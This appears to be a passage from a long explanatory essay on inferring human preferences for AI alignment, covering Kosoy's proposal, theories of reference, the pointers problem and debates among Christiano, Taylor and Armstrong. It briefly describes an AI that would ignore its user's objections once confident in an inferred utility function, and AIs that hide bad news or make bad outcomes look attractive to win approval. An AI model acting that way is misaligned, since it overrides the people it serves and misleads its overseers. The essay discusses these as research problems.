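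The new comparison also weakens the evidence from easy choices. In the canteen example, suppose half of the probability goes to policies that choose the same kind of dish every day, split equally between vegetarian and meat, and the other half is spread evenly over all 1,024 policies. About a quarter of policies drawn this way satisfy a preference for vegetarian dishes at least as well as the man does, so his score for that preference falls from 3.5 to −1. A very simple machine could have chosen the same lunches, so they are hardly evidence that he wants anything.

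The method works best for goals that are simple to state but hard to achieve. Winning at chess is an example, because the rules fit on a page but a description of how a grandmaster plays would fill many books. If someone keeps winning, wanting to win is a short explanation of their play, and few random policies would do as well. Most people pursue some goals like this, such as raising a healthy child. The method works less well for a preference for fruit over cake, which is easy to satisfy.

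Even chess raises a difficulty, because a short program could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation, given an extremely long time to run. A simplicity prior that ignores running time gives this program a fairly high probability, so the grandmaster no longer looks impressive. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader pointed out more generally that some powerful optimizers may score low because their programs are short. Kosoy agreed that this was important and said that a realistic measure would have to account for computing time.

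### Why success counts for more than failure

The reversed utility function loses because the formula counts policies that do at least as well as the person's, not because of either choice of random policies. If we instead counted policies that do at least as badly, and all policies were equally likely, "prefers meat dishes" would score 3.5 and "prefers vegetarian dishes" would score −3. The ten lunches and the description lengths are the same under either count.

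To count successes is to assume that people get what they want more often than they would by chance. This is a normative assumption. It resembles Russell's minimal rationality, but it concerns a person's whole policy instead of her obvious choices. Most people would accept it, and it is much weaker than assuming that people are nearly optimal. Because the proposal relies on a normative assumption, it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The more serious disagreement is about whether such a weak assumption is enough, and the example of the eater suggests that it isn't for people whose mistakes are regular.

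### How precise the answer could be

Kosoy conjectured that if exactly the same policy is ideal under two utility functions, the functions must be nearly equivalent. A reader asked about a Go program that would never enter a certain terrible position. Changing that position's value from −1 to −1.01 shouldn't affect its play. Kosoy replied that the conjecture was false as stated and suggested ways to repair it. Similarly, the smoker's policy may show that she would never jump off a bridge, but not how bad she thinks jumping would be.

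Kosoy notes a further ambiguity if the AI also has to infer what she believes. Someone who thinks lung disease is twice as likely as her neighbour does, but minds it half as much, may make all the same choices. Kosoy suggests inferring the product of probability and utility instead of separating them. The product is enough to predict what she will do. But an AI with better information than hers would need the two separately, so that it could plan using a corrected estimate of the risk while still respecting how much she minds the disease.

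When an AI uses the inferred utility function to help someone, errors in that function may cancel out the benefit of the AI's greater skill. Kosoy expects the inference to become exact only for an agent that already pursues its goals perfectly, and such an agent can't do any better. She hopes that the AI can gain an advantage from having more computing power than the person, but she has not yet shown that this outweighs the errors.

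Some critics object that people aren't coherent enough to have a utility function. Kosoy answers that asking whether an AI is good for us already assumes that we have fairly well-defined values. She compares these values to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers can use even though no exact fact settles which particles belong to the sun. Her argument is a good reason to start with a simple model of a person, but it doesn't show that one utility function will fit a person much better than all the others, as one point fits the sun. Kosoy is willing to extend the model if a person turns out to be better described as several agents, or as one agent whose preferences change over time.

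### What Kosoy considers unsolved

Agents in infra-Bayesian physicalism could act only as if nothing that happens had negative value. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* points out that this fits badly with the intuition that it is wrong to create people who suffer. The agents had this limitation because the original bridge transform could show that a program was running but never that it wasn't. An agent that prepares for the worst case therefore always had to allow that every terrible computation was already running somewhere, so preventing one could not improve its worst case.

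Ogren's new definitions remove this restriction. Roughly, they start from the possibilities in which no more programs are running than the physics requires. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change and expected it to interfere with learning, but Kosoy now describes the problem as apparently solved.

She is less confident about other parts of the proposal. She worries that the definition of a precursor has conceptual gaps. For instance, if a hypothesis implies that the engineer certainly built the AI, then supposing he didn't contradicts the hypothesis, and the mathematics gives no useful answer about what would have happened. She also has no concrete plan for the classifier that would distinguish human precursors from other agents, because it would need knowledge from outside computer science, perhaps including a rough model of the human brain. The proposal is still informal, and she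 says most of the work remains to be done.

The last weakness Kosoy lists is that the AI would not defer to its user. Once it was confident that it had found the right person and the right utility function, it would follow that function even if the user objected, unless the function gave weight to those objections. If it had mistaken the eater's tiredness for a love of cake, the eater could not correct it by saying so. Kosoy thinks that better tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning could reduce this danger, since people might notice the mistake before the AI acted on it.

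## What a person's preferences are about

Even if an AI had found the right person and the right program, and had labelled every part of the program correctly, it would still have to work out what each preference is for. A correctly labelled preference in the smoker's brain might be a preference for nicotine or for ten minutes away from her desk.

### Two thermostats

A simple thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools and closes a switch. The switch keeps the room from getting cold if it controls a heater, but makes a cold room colder if it controls an air conditioner. Two thermostats wired in these different ways are identical inside, so nobody could tell from their plans which one warms the room. A critic used this example in the discussion of June Ku's *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021). The critic added that without following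 the wires, we couldn't even tell whether two such thermostats have conflicting goals.

The critic thinks the same is true of people. A new superintelligence might conclude that humans value pleasurable brain states if the first human it met was receiving artificial pleasure through a wire in the brain. If it first met humans in their ancestral surroundings, it might conclude that they value nutritious food and healthy babies. The brains are basically the same in both cases, so the critic concludes that what a desire is for depends partly on what lies outside the head.

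### Reference from the inside

Ku disagrees in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, which builds all meanings from sense data and logical and causal combinations of them. Sense data refer only to their own occurrence, and the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states. On this view, if the two thermostats want anything, they both want the strip to stay straight, and the one with the air conditioner is bad at keeping it straight.

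A brain can refer to things outside itself if it reasons in the right way. Suppose a woman smells smoke. She looks for the fire, though holding her nose would do just as well if she only wanted the smell to stop. She would also still expect the alarm to go off if she held her nose. Her brain treats the smell and the alarm as effects of a common cause. Ku would say that her thoughts are about "the cause of this smell and that alarm", because this explains how her brain works better than "this smell" does.

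Philosophers call the rule that determines what a phrase refers to in each possible world its *intension*. "The cause of the smell" refers to burnt toast in one world and a burning sofa in another, but the rule in her head is the same. Ku contrasts this with the causal theory of reference, on which a word refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to its use.

Ku's method also handles the artificial pleasure example. It is based on how a brain would respond to all possible inputs, so it should find the same preferences in two identical brains wherever they are. The woman with the wire still wants a healthy child if she would respond to news of a child's illness as other people do. However, years of artificial pleasure would probably change her brain, and then the method might find different preferences.

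### Better for whom?

The critic accepted that reference depends on which explanation is better, but asked, "better explanation for whom?" Laplace's demon is an imaginary being that knows the position and motion of every particle. It could predict which button a person will press and the state of every atom in her brain without mentioning what she wants. The critic would therefore have to tell the demon to "model me according to my own standards for intentionality". On this view, preferences belong to a model of the person, and an AI should work them out together with its model of the world.

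The demon would find this instruction hard to follow. A person's standards for interpreting people are also in her brain, so the demon would need some way of interpreting her before it could find them. Somebody has to supply a first set of standards, as Ku does with compression and charity. John McCarthy's *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) supports the critic on one point, since it argues that concepts such as belief are meaningful only within approximate theories, which the demon doesn't need.

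### Dennett's Martians

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, answered a version of the demon argument. We can predict an object from its physical makeup or from its design, but we can also treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls the *intentional stance*. An observer who takes this stance follows a few rules:

- Attribute the true beliefs that are relevant to the agent's interests and that its experience has made available.
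- Attribute the desires it ought to have, starting with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain.
- Attribute a false belief or a harmful desire only with a special story about how it arose.
- Assume perfect rationality, then revise downwards as needed.

According to Dennett, anything whose behaviour these rules predict reliably and in detail really has beliefs and desires. A lectern doesn't qualify, because supposing that it wants to be at the centre of the civilized world only lets us predict that it will stay put, which we already knew. Under the stricter test in Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, an animal wants food if it seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensations, and no single physiological mechanism explains exactly those cases.

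Dennett imagines Martians who can predict the stock market particle by particle, including every finger movement of a broker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. If they didn't see that countless other movements and words would have had the same effect on the market, they would be missing a real pattern. The pattern exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions. This is a good reply to the worry that preferences exist only in an observer's interpretation. But it doesn't determine which pattern the demon should use, because Dennett accepts that two interpretations may fit a person about equally well.

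Dennett also discussed a thermostat that could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "belief" is only that something is too high or too low. Suppose we give it an eye that recognizes shivering people, the knowledge that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything except heating rooms. People have so many connections to their surroundings that almost no other surroundings could take their place. The two thermostats are therefore a poor guide to ordinary people, but a better one to someone receiving artificial pleasure, if the wire has replaced most of those connections.

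Some ambiguity always remains about what a person's preferences are about. Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that what its people call water has a different chemical makeup. A person moved there overnight wouldn't notice. Nothing in her head determines which liquid she wants to drink, so Dennett uses her actual location to decide. By the same reasoning, her beliefs about "the boiler" are about the one in her own cellar.

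### Everything physical about Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives the interpreter all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including his history and what causes what. He asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means, and proposes six constraints:

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and wants roughly what we would have if we had lived his life |
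| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his movements |
| Truthfulness | He tries to say "lion" only when there is a lion, and expects the same of others |
| Generativity | A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences |
| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

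Lewis regards these as common-sense platitudes that define belief, desire and meaning. Karl's beliefs and desires are whatever satisfies them well enough. In *Lewis on Intentionality*, Stalnaker calls Lewis's strategy the best developed internalist one he knows, which would put Lewis closer to Ku than to the critic. But Karl's physical history includes the evidence he has encountered, so the interpreter can also use facts from outside his head.

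Lewis accepts that several interpretations may be equally good when none satisfies every principle perfectly, and gives the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. The smoker is probably another. But he doesn't accept that two interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly and still differ on what Karl wants. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we hadn't found all the constraints. He calls this a credo, and it doesn't assure an AI that the six principles are enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the opposing view, which goes back to W. V. Quine, that no interpretation can be the only correct one.

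In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis wrote that he had stated the problem too individualistically, since Karl isn't the only being of his kind. This may help with artificial pleasure, because an AI that interprets a brain partly by looking at similar brains will find that very few of them have a wire.

### The pointers problem

Even a correct interpretation of a person's thoughts may be hard for an AI to use. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) shows why with an idealized person who has a causal model of the world and always maximizes expected utility. Most variables in her model are *latent*, meaning she infers them instead of observing them. She sees patches of colour and infers trees, or sees a smile and infers happiness. Her utility function takes these latent variables as inputs.

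A person cares about how things really are, not just her estimates of them. If a friend went missing ten years ago, she wants him to be happy, even if she will never find out whether he is. An AI that only made her believe he was happy wouldn't have given her what she wanted.

The AI's model of the world may be much better than the person's. If the AI plans with her model, it will make her mistakes, but if it plans with its own, the things she cares about may not appear in that model. The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the AI's model, if any, correspond to the ones in hers. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* leaves this problem aside, because Ku assumes that the AI already has the right list of what the world contains.

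Asking a person to rank outcomes isn't enough to learn what she prefers. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds. She ranks the worlds with mass graves on the news low, and the AI learns to prefer worlds where the killing goes unreported. She could rank the AI's possible actions instead, but she can't foresee all their effects, and some may not fit her model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted a medieval farmer's.

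Some of the concepts in a person's preferences correspond to nothing in the world. If she wants her ancestors' ghosts to be happy, no arrangement of the world makes that true. Other concepts, such as trees, should translate well. Even an alien would notice trees, because examining one tells you a lot about the next. The difficult cases are the concepts between these two extremes.

### A jade bracelet

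A woman asks an AI to buy her granddaughter a jade bracelet. She thinks of jade as one kind of stone, but people use the word for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The AI's model contains both minerals but has no entry for jade. Suppose a nephrite bracelet costs $200 and a jadeite one $2,000, and that all six pieces she owns are nephrite, though she doesn't know it. The AI could translate "jade" in at least three ways:

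| "Jade" means | Reason | What to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Nephrite | It is the stone she learned the word from | Nephrite |
| Either mineral | Both fit her idea of a tough green stone for carving | Nephrite, because it costs less |
| Jadeite | The jewellers she trusts call only this "real jade" | Jadeite |

The first translation follows the causal theory of reference, and the second follows her description, as Ku's approach might. Under both, the AI should buy the same bracelet as long as the shop has nephrite. If the nephrite runs out, the AI should buy nothing under the first translation and jadeite under the second.

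Lewis later suggested that words tend to refer to especially natural properties, which philosophers call *reference magnets*. A single mineral is more natural than "jadeite or nephrite", so this would count against the second translation, but it wouldn't help us choose between the other two. The philosopher David Chalmers finds the idea interesting but sees little reason to think that such properties determine what words refer to largely independently of how we think.

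In a review of Wentworth's post, Vanessa Kosoy proposed a way for a person's values to still apply after discoveries like this one. The woman has a coarse model, in which a bracelet is either jade or not, and a reward function r for its states. Every more detailed hypothesis about the world comes with a map, ι, from its states to the coarse ones. The reward for a detailed state s is then r(ι(s)). If the map sends both minerals to "jade", she values them equally.

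The map also has to be consistent with how things change. Suppose a fall breaks a nephrite bracelet 5 percent of the time and a jadeite one 20 percent of the time. Both minerals can count as jade if her coarse model allows any chance of breakage up to 50 percent, but jadeite could not if she were certain that jade breaks exactly 5 percent of the time. Kosoy's coarse models therefore deliberately allow a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

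This explains how a person can value something before she knows what it is made of. But it isn't enough for the AI to identify which map she uses, because a map that counts only nephrite as jade may pass the same test. Kosoy wants the AI to adopt the person's initial beliefs, including her maps, along with her utility function. The AI could still do better than she does because it would have other ways to observe and act, including access to a computer. For example, it could send a stone to a laboratory.

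### What a utility function takes as input

Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) argues against a common picture of utility, in which a utility function takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns a number that a program could compute. A function that values beauty would then have to include a way of detecting beauty in an arrangement of particles, but people valued beauty long before they had heard of particles.

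Demski prefers a framework by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which a person assigns utilities directly to events she can think about, such as "the bracelet is jade". She never has to consider a complete universe. Her utilities only have to be consistent with one another. If X and Y can't both be true, then

U(X or Y) = [P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

Suppose the woman values a jade bracelet at 10 and then learns that it could be jadeite or nephrite, which she considers equally likely. Their values must average 10. She could value both at 10, or jadeite at 14 and nephrite at 6, or jadeite at 20 and nephrite at 0. Under the framework, she can keep her old preference while she decides among these valuations, but the framework doesn't determine which one she should choose.

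Demski's other objection is that some reasonable preferences aren't computable. Suppose a person gains 10 points if she ever presses a button and loses 10 if she never does. A program that searched her whole future for a press would run forever if there wasn't one. If she assigns utilities to events instead, she can calculate her expected utility from probabilities, without knowing whether she will ever press the button. Suppose she starts with a probability of 1/2 that she will never press it, 1/4 that she will first press it on day one, 1/8 on day two and so on. Her expected utility is then 0, and after three days without a press it falls to about −7.8.

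Kosoy agrees that utility shouldn't be a function of particles, but thinks Demski gives up too much. She replies that a utility function can take high-level states as its inputs, with physics added later as a more detailed model of how those states behave. The map for jade is an example. She also objects that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework doesn't specify the language of the events or how their utilities should change with evidence. Using events also doesn't always make the button problem computable. If someone picks a computer program at random and the woman presses the button when the program halts, no program can compute the probability that she ever presses it.

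Demski answered that people have no single set of high-level states. A person may think like an economist in one conversation and like a hippie in the next, and reconciling the two takes philosophical work. Kosoy would instead treat a person's preferences as changing over time and have the AI learn how they change. Both reject physical states as the starting point. Kosoy's approach seems better suited to concepts that a discovery merely refines, while Demski's leaves more room for a person who hasn't yet decided what her concept covers.

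### Testing what a preference is about

Behaviour can settle some questions about reference. To find out what the smoker wants from a cigarette, the AI could separate the nicotine from the break:

| What she gets | If she wants nicotine | If she wants the break |
|---|---|---|
| A nicotine patch at her desk | She leaves the packet alone | She still goes out to smoke |
| Ten minutes outside without nicotine | She still wants a cigarette | She goes back to work content |

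It can also help to distinguish wanting something to be true from wanting to believe it. Wentworth gives the example of a customer who pays to have a plaque engraved with his name and launched out of the solar system. If the engraver left his name off, the customer might never find out. Suppose he could pay extra for an inspector who would correct any omission without telling him. He would have little reason to pay if he only wanted to believe his name was there.

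These tests work because the person can tell the options apart and affect which one happens. Her choices can't show which of two liquids she wants if she can't tell them apart and nobody tells her that they differ. They also can't show how much she values the happiness of people she will never affect, just as the smoker's choices couldn't show whether she is happier on dry days. De Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* calls predicting the rest of someone's values from such a limited sample the value generalization problem. The AI could offer her a chance to help a distant stranger, but that would bring the stranger within her reach. To apply the result to people she can't affect, the AI would have to assume that she doesn't value people more once she can help them.

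The AI could also tell the woman about the two minerals and see which bracelet she picks. If she picks jadeite, her choice won't show whether she meant jadeite all along or has just decided to care about it from now on.

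## From inferred preferences to what a person would prefer

The woman buying the bracelet may not have meant either mineral before someone told her there were two. In that case, even an AI that knew everything about her brain couldn't tell which one she meant, because she hadn't yet settled on one. The methods described so far look for preferences that already exist, and an AI would then use those preferences to decide things the person has never faced. Vanessa Kosoy, Paul Christiano and another AI researcher, Jessica Taylor, debated online whether this can work, some years before Kosoy proposed PreDCA.

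### Kosoy's argument from mistakes

Kosoy begins with the fact that people call some of their own choices mistakes. Someone who finds out that a bias led her to overpay usually thinks it was stupid to pay so much, not that she has no idea what she wants. A mistake is a failure to meet some standard, so she must have one. Unless the standard exists outside the physical universe, it must be a fact about physical things, most plausibly her brain, and an AI that studied her closely enough could find it. Kosoy thinks the standard is a utility function. She claims that it is the right guide to what people should have done, not that they maximize it.

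Kosoy also argues that a machine could carry out the search. Suppose we meet an alien species, the Zerg, whose values and biases are unlike ours. The Zerg cooperate fully, and thousands of brilliant scientists study them for generations. Kosoy expects the scientists to reach a satisfactory understanding of what the Zerg value. If outsiders could never learn this, it would be hard to see how one human could learn even roughly what another values. She expects the scientists then to do the same for a second species and a third, by which point their work would resemble the discovery of physical laws. Solomonoff's universal prior gives a mathematical rule for discovering physical laws, so there is probably a rule for discovering values too.

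This is a good argument against the view that values are unknowable in principle, but a weaker one for the claim that each person has a single standard. The smoker may call Monday's cigarette a mistake because of her lungs, and on Friday regret refusing one from an old friend she will never see again. Each regret presupposes a standard, but not necessarily the same one. The scientists also have the advantage that they can ask the Zerg whether their interpretation is correct, and they assume that the answers are mostly sincere and well informed. That assumption is normative, and a rule that automated their work would have to include it.

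### Christiano's reply

Christiano replied that he doubted the conclusion even without considering aliens. He doesn't think even his own behaviour is well described by a map from states of the world to how much he likes them. His answers to questions can reveal a lot about what he wants, including which things he would consider bad even if he liked them at the time, but they don't define a utility function.

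Christiano listed four simple ways in which a person could fail to have fixed preferences. She could be made up of interacting processes with different goals. Her preferences could change over time, or depend on which options are available. She could also have conflicting preferences about her own preferences, and how she resolves them could depend on the order in which she thinks things through. He expects real people to be messier than any of these.

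The last possibility is the most troublesome for an AI trying to infer what the smoker would prefer on reflection. Suppose she cares deeply about her independence. If she first reads how tobacco companies design cigarettes to keep their customers, she may see smoking as obedience and quit for good. If she instead starts with a history of governments telling people how to live, she may see quitting as obedience and defend her habit for the rest of her life. Her brain today could lead her to either conclusion without any error on her part, and even a complete description of it wouldn't show which one to count as her preference on reflection.

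Kosoy asked what it could mean for a choice to be wrong if there were no real values behind it. Christiano doubted that his models have this consequence, and he seems right, since a man whose preferences change every week can still get on the wrong train. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes the criticism further, rejecting both the assumption that people approximately maximize a utility or reward function and the use of preferences as the basic material of ethics.

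### A committee with a plot of land

To test Kosoy's method, Christiano asked what it would infer from the decisions of a committee. The right answer seems to be some compromise between the members, so the method should find one. Suppose Ana and Ben have to decide what to build on a plot of land:

| Project | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis courts | 10 | 0 |
| Swimming pool | 7 | 6 |
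| Library | 0 | 10 |
| Car park | 3 | 3 |

They choose the pool. This choice is *efficient*, because no other project or lottery between projects would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. Kosoy pointed out that any efficient choice maximizes some weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights. If Ana's weight is w and Ben's is 1 − w, the pool's weighted sum is 7w + 6(1 − w), or 6 + w. This is at least as much as the tennis courts' 10w if w is at most 2/3, and at least as much as the library's 10(1 − w) if w is at least 4/11. Any weight for Ana between about 0.36 and 0.67 is therefore consistent with the choice.

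An observer who sees only the decision doesn't know the numbers in the table, and many utility functions besides the weighted sum would also make the pool the best choice. But the weighted sum always fits. As the committee faces more complicated decisions, fewer other functions fit all of them, and those that do are closer to the weighted sum. Kosoy concluded that her method would infer approximately that sum.

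Now suppose Ana and Ben have fallen out and neither will support anything the other proposes, so the land becomes a car park. The pool would be better for both of them, so no weights can make the car park the best choice. The observer can still find a utility function that fits, such as one that values parking for its own sake, but it won't represent a compromise between Ana and Ben. Christiano objected that Kosoy's result assumes the committee has already learned to compromise efficiently, which hardly any real committee has. He saw no way to recover a good compromise from bad decisions except to work out how the members would deliberate and then run that deliberation.

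A single person can be like this committee. Some smokers buy a packet, smoke one cigarette, throw the rest away and buy another packet the next day. If such a smoker could trust herself with the rest of the packet, she could keep it and smoke one cigarette a day for much less money. Her behaviour is therefore inefficient however we weigh her pleasure, health and money. An AI that assumed her choices were an efficient compromise between the three might wrongly conclude that she enjoys throwing cigarettes away.

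Even when a committee chooses efficiently, its past choices may not show an AI what it would choose from new options. Suppose Ana and Ben chose the pool, and the AI infers that their preferences have equal weight. It then finds it could build a private garden worth 16 to Ana and nothing to Ben. The garden's total is 16 and the pool's is 13, so the AI builds the garden, which Ben would never have accepted. Under a well-known rule by the mathematician John Nash, bargainers should instead maximize the product of their gains over having no agreement. If having no agreement is worth nothing to either of them, this rule also selects the pool from the original list, so their choice doesn't show which rule they follow. Once the garden is available, Nash's rule selects a lottery that gives them the pool with probability 8/9 and the garden otherwise. Kosoy noticed that her method doesn't preserve Nash's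 solution when new options appear, and wasn't sure how serious a flaw this was.

### Choosing a pill

Kosoy thought her method could handle people who make poor decisions if it treated their mistakes as unfinished reasoning. In her example, a man is ill and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a homeopathic pill will cure him and a conventional one won't. He also hears the result of a clinical trial that shows which pill works, but he is able to work this out only if he has time to think and isn't in a hurry.

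| | The trial favours the conventional pill | The trial favours the homeopathic pill |
|---|---|---|
| In a hurry | He takes the homeopathic pill | He takes the homeopathic pill |
| After thinking | He takes the conventional pill | He takes the homeopathic pill |

A liking for homeopathic pills explains only three of these choices, while a wish to get well explains all four if the AI allows that he sometimes hasn't worked out the consequences of what he knows.

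The model also explains why the AI should give more weight to the choice he makes after thinking. Suppose that such trials always get the right answer, and that this one favours the conventional pill. A world in which the homeopathic pill works anyway is then impossible, but when the man is in a hurry, he thinks it is 90 percent likely. Let A be how much more he values taking the homeopathic pill than the conventional one in that impossible world, and B the same difference in the real world. His hurried choice shows that

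0.9A + 0.1B ≥ 0

while his choice after thinking shows that B ≤ 0. If getting well is worth 1 point to him, then A is 1 and B is −1, and both conditions hold. The hurried choice depends mostly on A, which is about a world that cannot exist. The AI only has to act in worlds that can, so it needs B, and it gives him the conventional pill even when he is in too much of a hurry to choose it himself.

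The same approach would answer questions that a person has never thought through. Kosoy imagined that the Zerg hold "rubes" sacred and find "bleggs" abhorrent. The Zerg all agree that red cubes are rubes and that blue egg-shaped objects are bleggs, but they disagree about blue cubes. If they would conclude after enough thought that blue cubes are rubes, the AI should treat blue cubes as valuable to the Zerg now.

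This works only if further thought would always lead them to the same conclusion, which is what Christiano doubted. It also assumes that thinking brings people closer to what they want. The example of the man with the pills supports this, but the smoker may have thought about her habit every day for twenty years. Kosoy also acknowledged the risk that an AI looking for a utility function and a pattern of unfinished reasoning at the same time could adjust both to fit almost anything. She expected the correct mathematics to prevent this, but she didn't have it.

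### How anyone would notice an error

Taylor raised a more practical objection. If a method for extracting values gave the wrong answer, nothing would show that it was wrong. If an AI predicts that the smoker will buy cigarettes on Thursday, we can check on Thursday, but nothing that happens then will contradict its conclusion that buying them would be a mistake. The designers would have to get the theory of decision-making, the prior and the account of human error right on the first attempt, because they would have no failed tests to learn from.

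This also weakens the comparison between the Zerg and physics, because experiments could test the scientists' predictions about the Zerg but not their conclusions about what the Zerg value.

Taylor would rather use predictions of behaviour directly. For example, an AI could do what it predicts a person would do in its place, or what it predicts the person would approve of. The rule for using the predictions could still be flawed, but Taylor thinks a reliable rule would be much easier to design than a complete theory of the mind.

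Kosoy agreed that testing is very hard. She suggested checking an inferred utility function on simple scenarios that we can describe exactly. For instance, we could check that it ranks a world where the smoker quits and is happy above one where she dies. The function could pass every such test and still rank complicated worlds absurdly, but Kosoy thinks the tests would be fairly strong evidence if there were already good theoretical reasons to trust it. She also objected that an AI seeking approval might learn to make bad outcomes look attractive. We can check whether a person will approve, but checking whether she is right to approve is no easier than checking an inferred utility function. The advantage of Taylor's approach is that the person can still change her mind and say so.

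### What a person would conclude after long reflection

Christiano's own proposal also uses predictions, but about a situation that will never occur. *Indirect decision theory* states the basic idea, which is to define the utility of a world as how good someone would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of approach *indirect normativity*. In the version Christiano published in 2012, the AI's goal is whatever a particular person would settle on after thinking for a very long time in a simulated environment, with a powerful computer to help.

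The AI would only have to reason about how the simulation would probably end. Running it would take far too long. We can already be confident that the smoker wouldn't decide, after a thousand years of thought, that she wants her children poisoned. The proposal also doesn't need a theory of how people are organized inside. If Ana and Ben were the ones reflecting, they could spend the first century resolving their quarrel.

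It does need an exact specification of the person who does the reflecting. Christiano used the simplest program that fits a record of the person's behaviour, which has the hazards described earlier. The alternative is to build the specification by hand, which would take a great deal of neuroscience. Kosoy pointed out that her own approach needs a specified person too. Her approach, however, infers the utility function directly from that specification, without a simulated environment or a language in which the person reports her conclusions. Taylor's objection also applies to the proposal, because we can check the AI's prediction of what the smoker will say tomorrow, but not its prediction of what she would say after a thousand years.

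Stuart Armstrong objected that the reflection could go wrong. People in an artificial environment could become very strange, or give in to social pressure from one another. We can describe these failures in advance and recognize that the result would not be what the person values. Armstrong concluded that the result of reflection can't define her values, since we would need some other idea of them to tell whether it had gone wrong. This is a convincing objection to using reflection as a definition, but reflection may still be a good way to find out what she values.

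Christiano later changed the proposal so that it no longer depends on one person in an artificial environment. In the newer version, people go on living in the real world under their AI's protection, and they can leave hard questions to their later, better-informed selves. The AI would then only have to make predictions about people much like those who will really exist. It considers many possible futures and uses people's complaints to reject the bad ones. Christiano acknowledged that someone in one of those futures might realize that an earlier decision was a mistake, but keep quiet because correcting it would mean that she never existed.

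Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* finds three problems with defining values by ideal reflection: circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. Choosing which kind of reflection counts as ideal already requires values, and different kinds may lead to different conclusions. The definition also treats a person as waiting to discover her values, when she may have to decide on them. Carlsmith thinks two modest claims still hold. Someone who already values a thing can make mistakes in pursuing it, and people can choose how much authority to give the conclusions of various processes. The first claim covers the man with the pills, who wanted to get well all along. Only the second applies to the smoker who could come to see either smoking or quitting as obedience.

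### Adding up partial preferences

Armstrong accepts that a person's preferences conflict, and proposes to build a utility function from them instead of discovering one. The Future of Life Institute (2019) describes his plan as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inference, while people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method for combining the results.

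In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong starts with *partial preferences*. People often form a mental model of a situation and label some of the possibilities in it as better than others. For example, "I would rather be rich than poor" compares two situations that differ in one respect. The AI would collect the partial preferences a person has at a given time, including those she would express if someone asked her a short hypothetical question. The questions have to be short because a long discussion could create the preference it was meant to reveal. The AI would then extend each group of similar preferences to new situations, give each one a weight and add them up. Preferences about preferences would change the weights before the addition.

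Suppose the smoker is about to take a break. A cigarette is worth 5 points to her, her colleagues' company is worth 3, and the harm to her health counts for −4. Smoking with her colleagues totals 4 points, and joining them without smoking totals 3. If her wish not to want cigarettes halves the value of the cigarette, smoking falls to 1.5 points, and the AI should help her join them without one. But she may also wish that she worried less about her health. If this wish halves the weight of the harm, smoking rises to 3.5 points and again scores higher. The result depends on how much a preference about preferences can change a weight. Her own preferences about how to combine preferences may help to settle this, but the designers still have to choose a starting rule.

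Sometimes no utility function can satisfy all of a person's partial preferences. Armstrong's example in *toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* is someone who thinks that Australia's cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. Each city would need a higher score than the one before, but the last city is next to the first. One possible rule is to aim for each city to score 1 point more than the one before it, and to choose the scores that minimise the sum of the squared errors. Since the differences around the whole coast must add up to zero, the best fit gives every city the same score. This is a sensible way to resolve the contradiction, but it makes the AI indifferent between neighbouring cities even though the person clearly preferred one to the other. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong worked through a simple agent with contradictory preferences,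 which suggested to him that there might be a cleaner way of combining them than his original one.

He wants a single utility function because agents with inconsistent preferences tend to change when they can modify themselves, and he would rather combine a person's preferences carefully than let them drift. The method would also correct for false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they mistakenly expect the relationship to bring them happiness and respect, the AI would serve their wish for happiness and respect and steer them away from the relationship. The method would not correct for bad character, so a cruel person's utility function would be cruel.

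A critic in the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants* argued that partial preferences are no easier to identify than preferences, because someone still has to decide which models and labels belong to the person. When the smoker imagines what her doctor would think of her, the model in her brain labels smoking as bad, but that label represents the doctor's opinion. The critic also raised the pointers problem, arguing that an AI that used a person's own models would copy their errors. Armstrong answered with the example of a drowning man. Armstrong's idea that he should help the man doesn't specify exactly how, so an AI could act on it with technology Armstrong has never heard of. He said the preference is clear in typical cases like this one, and that the AI should give it less weight in cases that barely count as drowning or helping. He conceded that the neuroscience needed to find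 such models was mostly science fiction. The critic still considered this the most promising approach to learning values.

Charlie Steiner is more doubtful in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*. Image recognition researchers spent years designing features by hand, then did much better with large models that learned their own. Steiner suspects that learned models will also do better than Armstrong's list of preference types and combination rules. He also trusts the result less with each added step of reasoning about preferences, because people often recommend principles that would be disastrous if anyone followed them.

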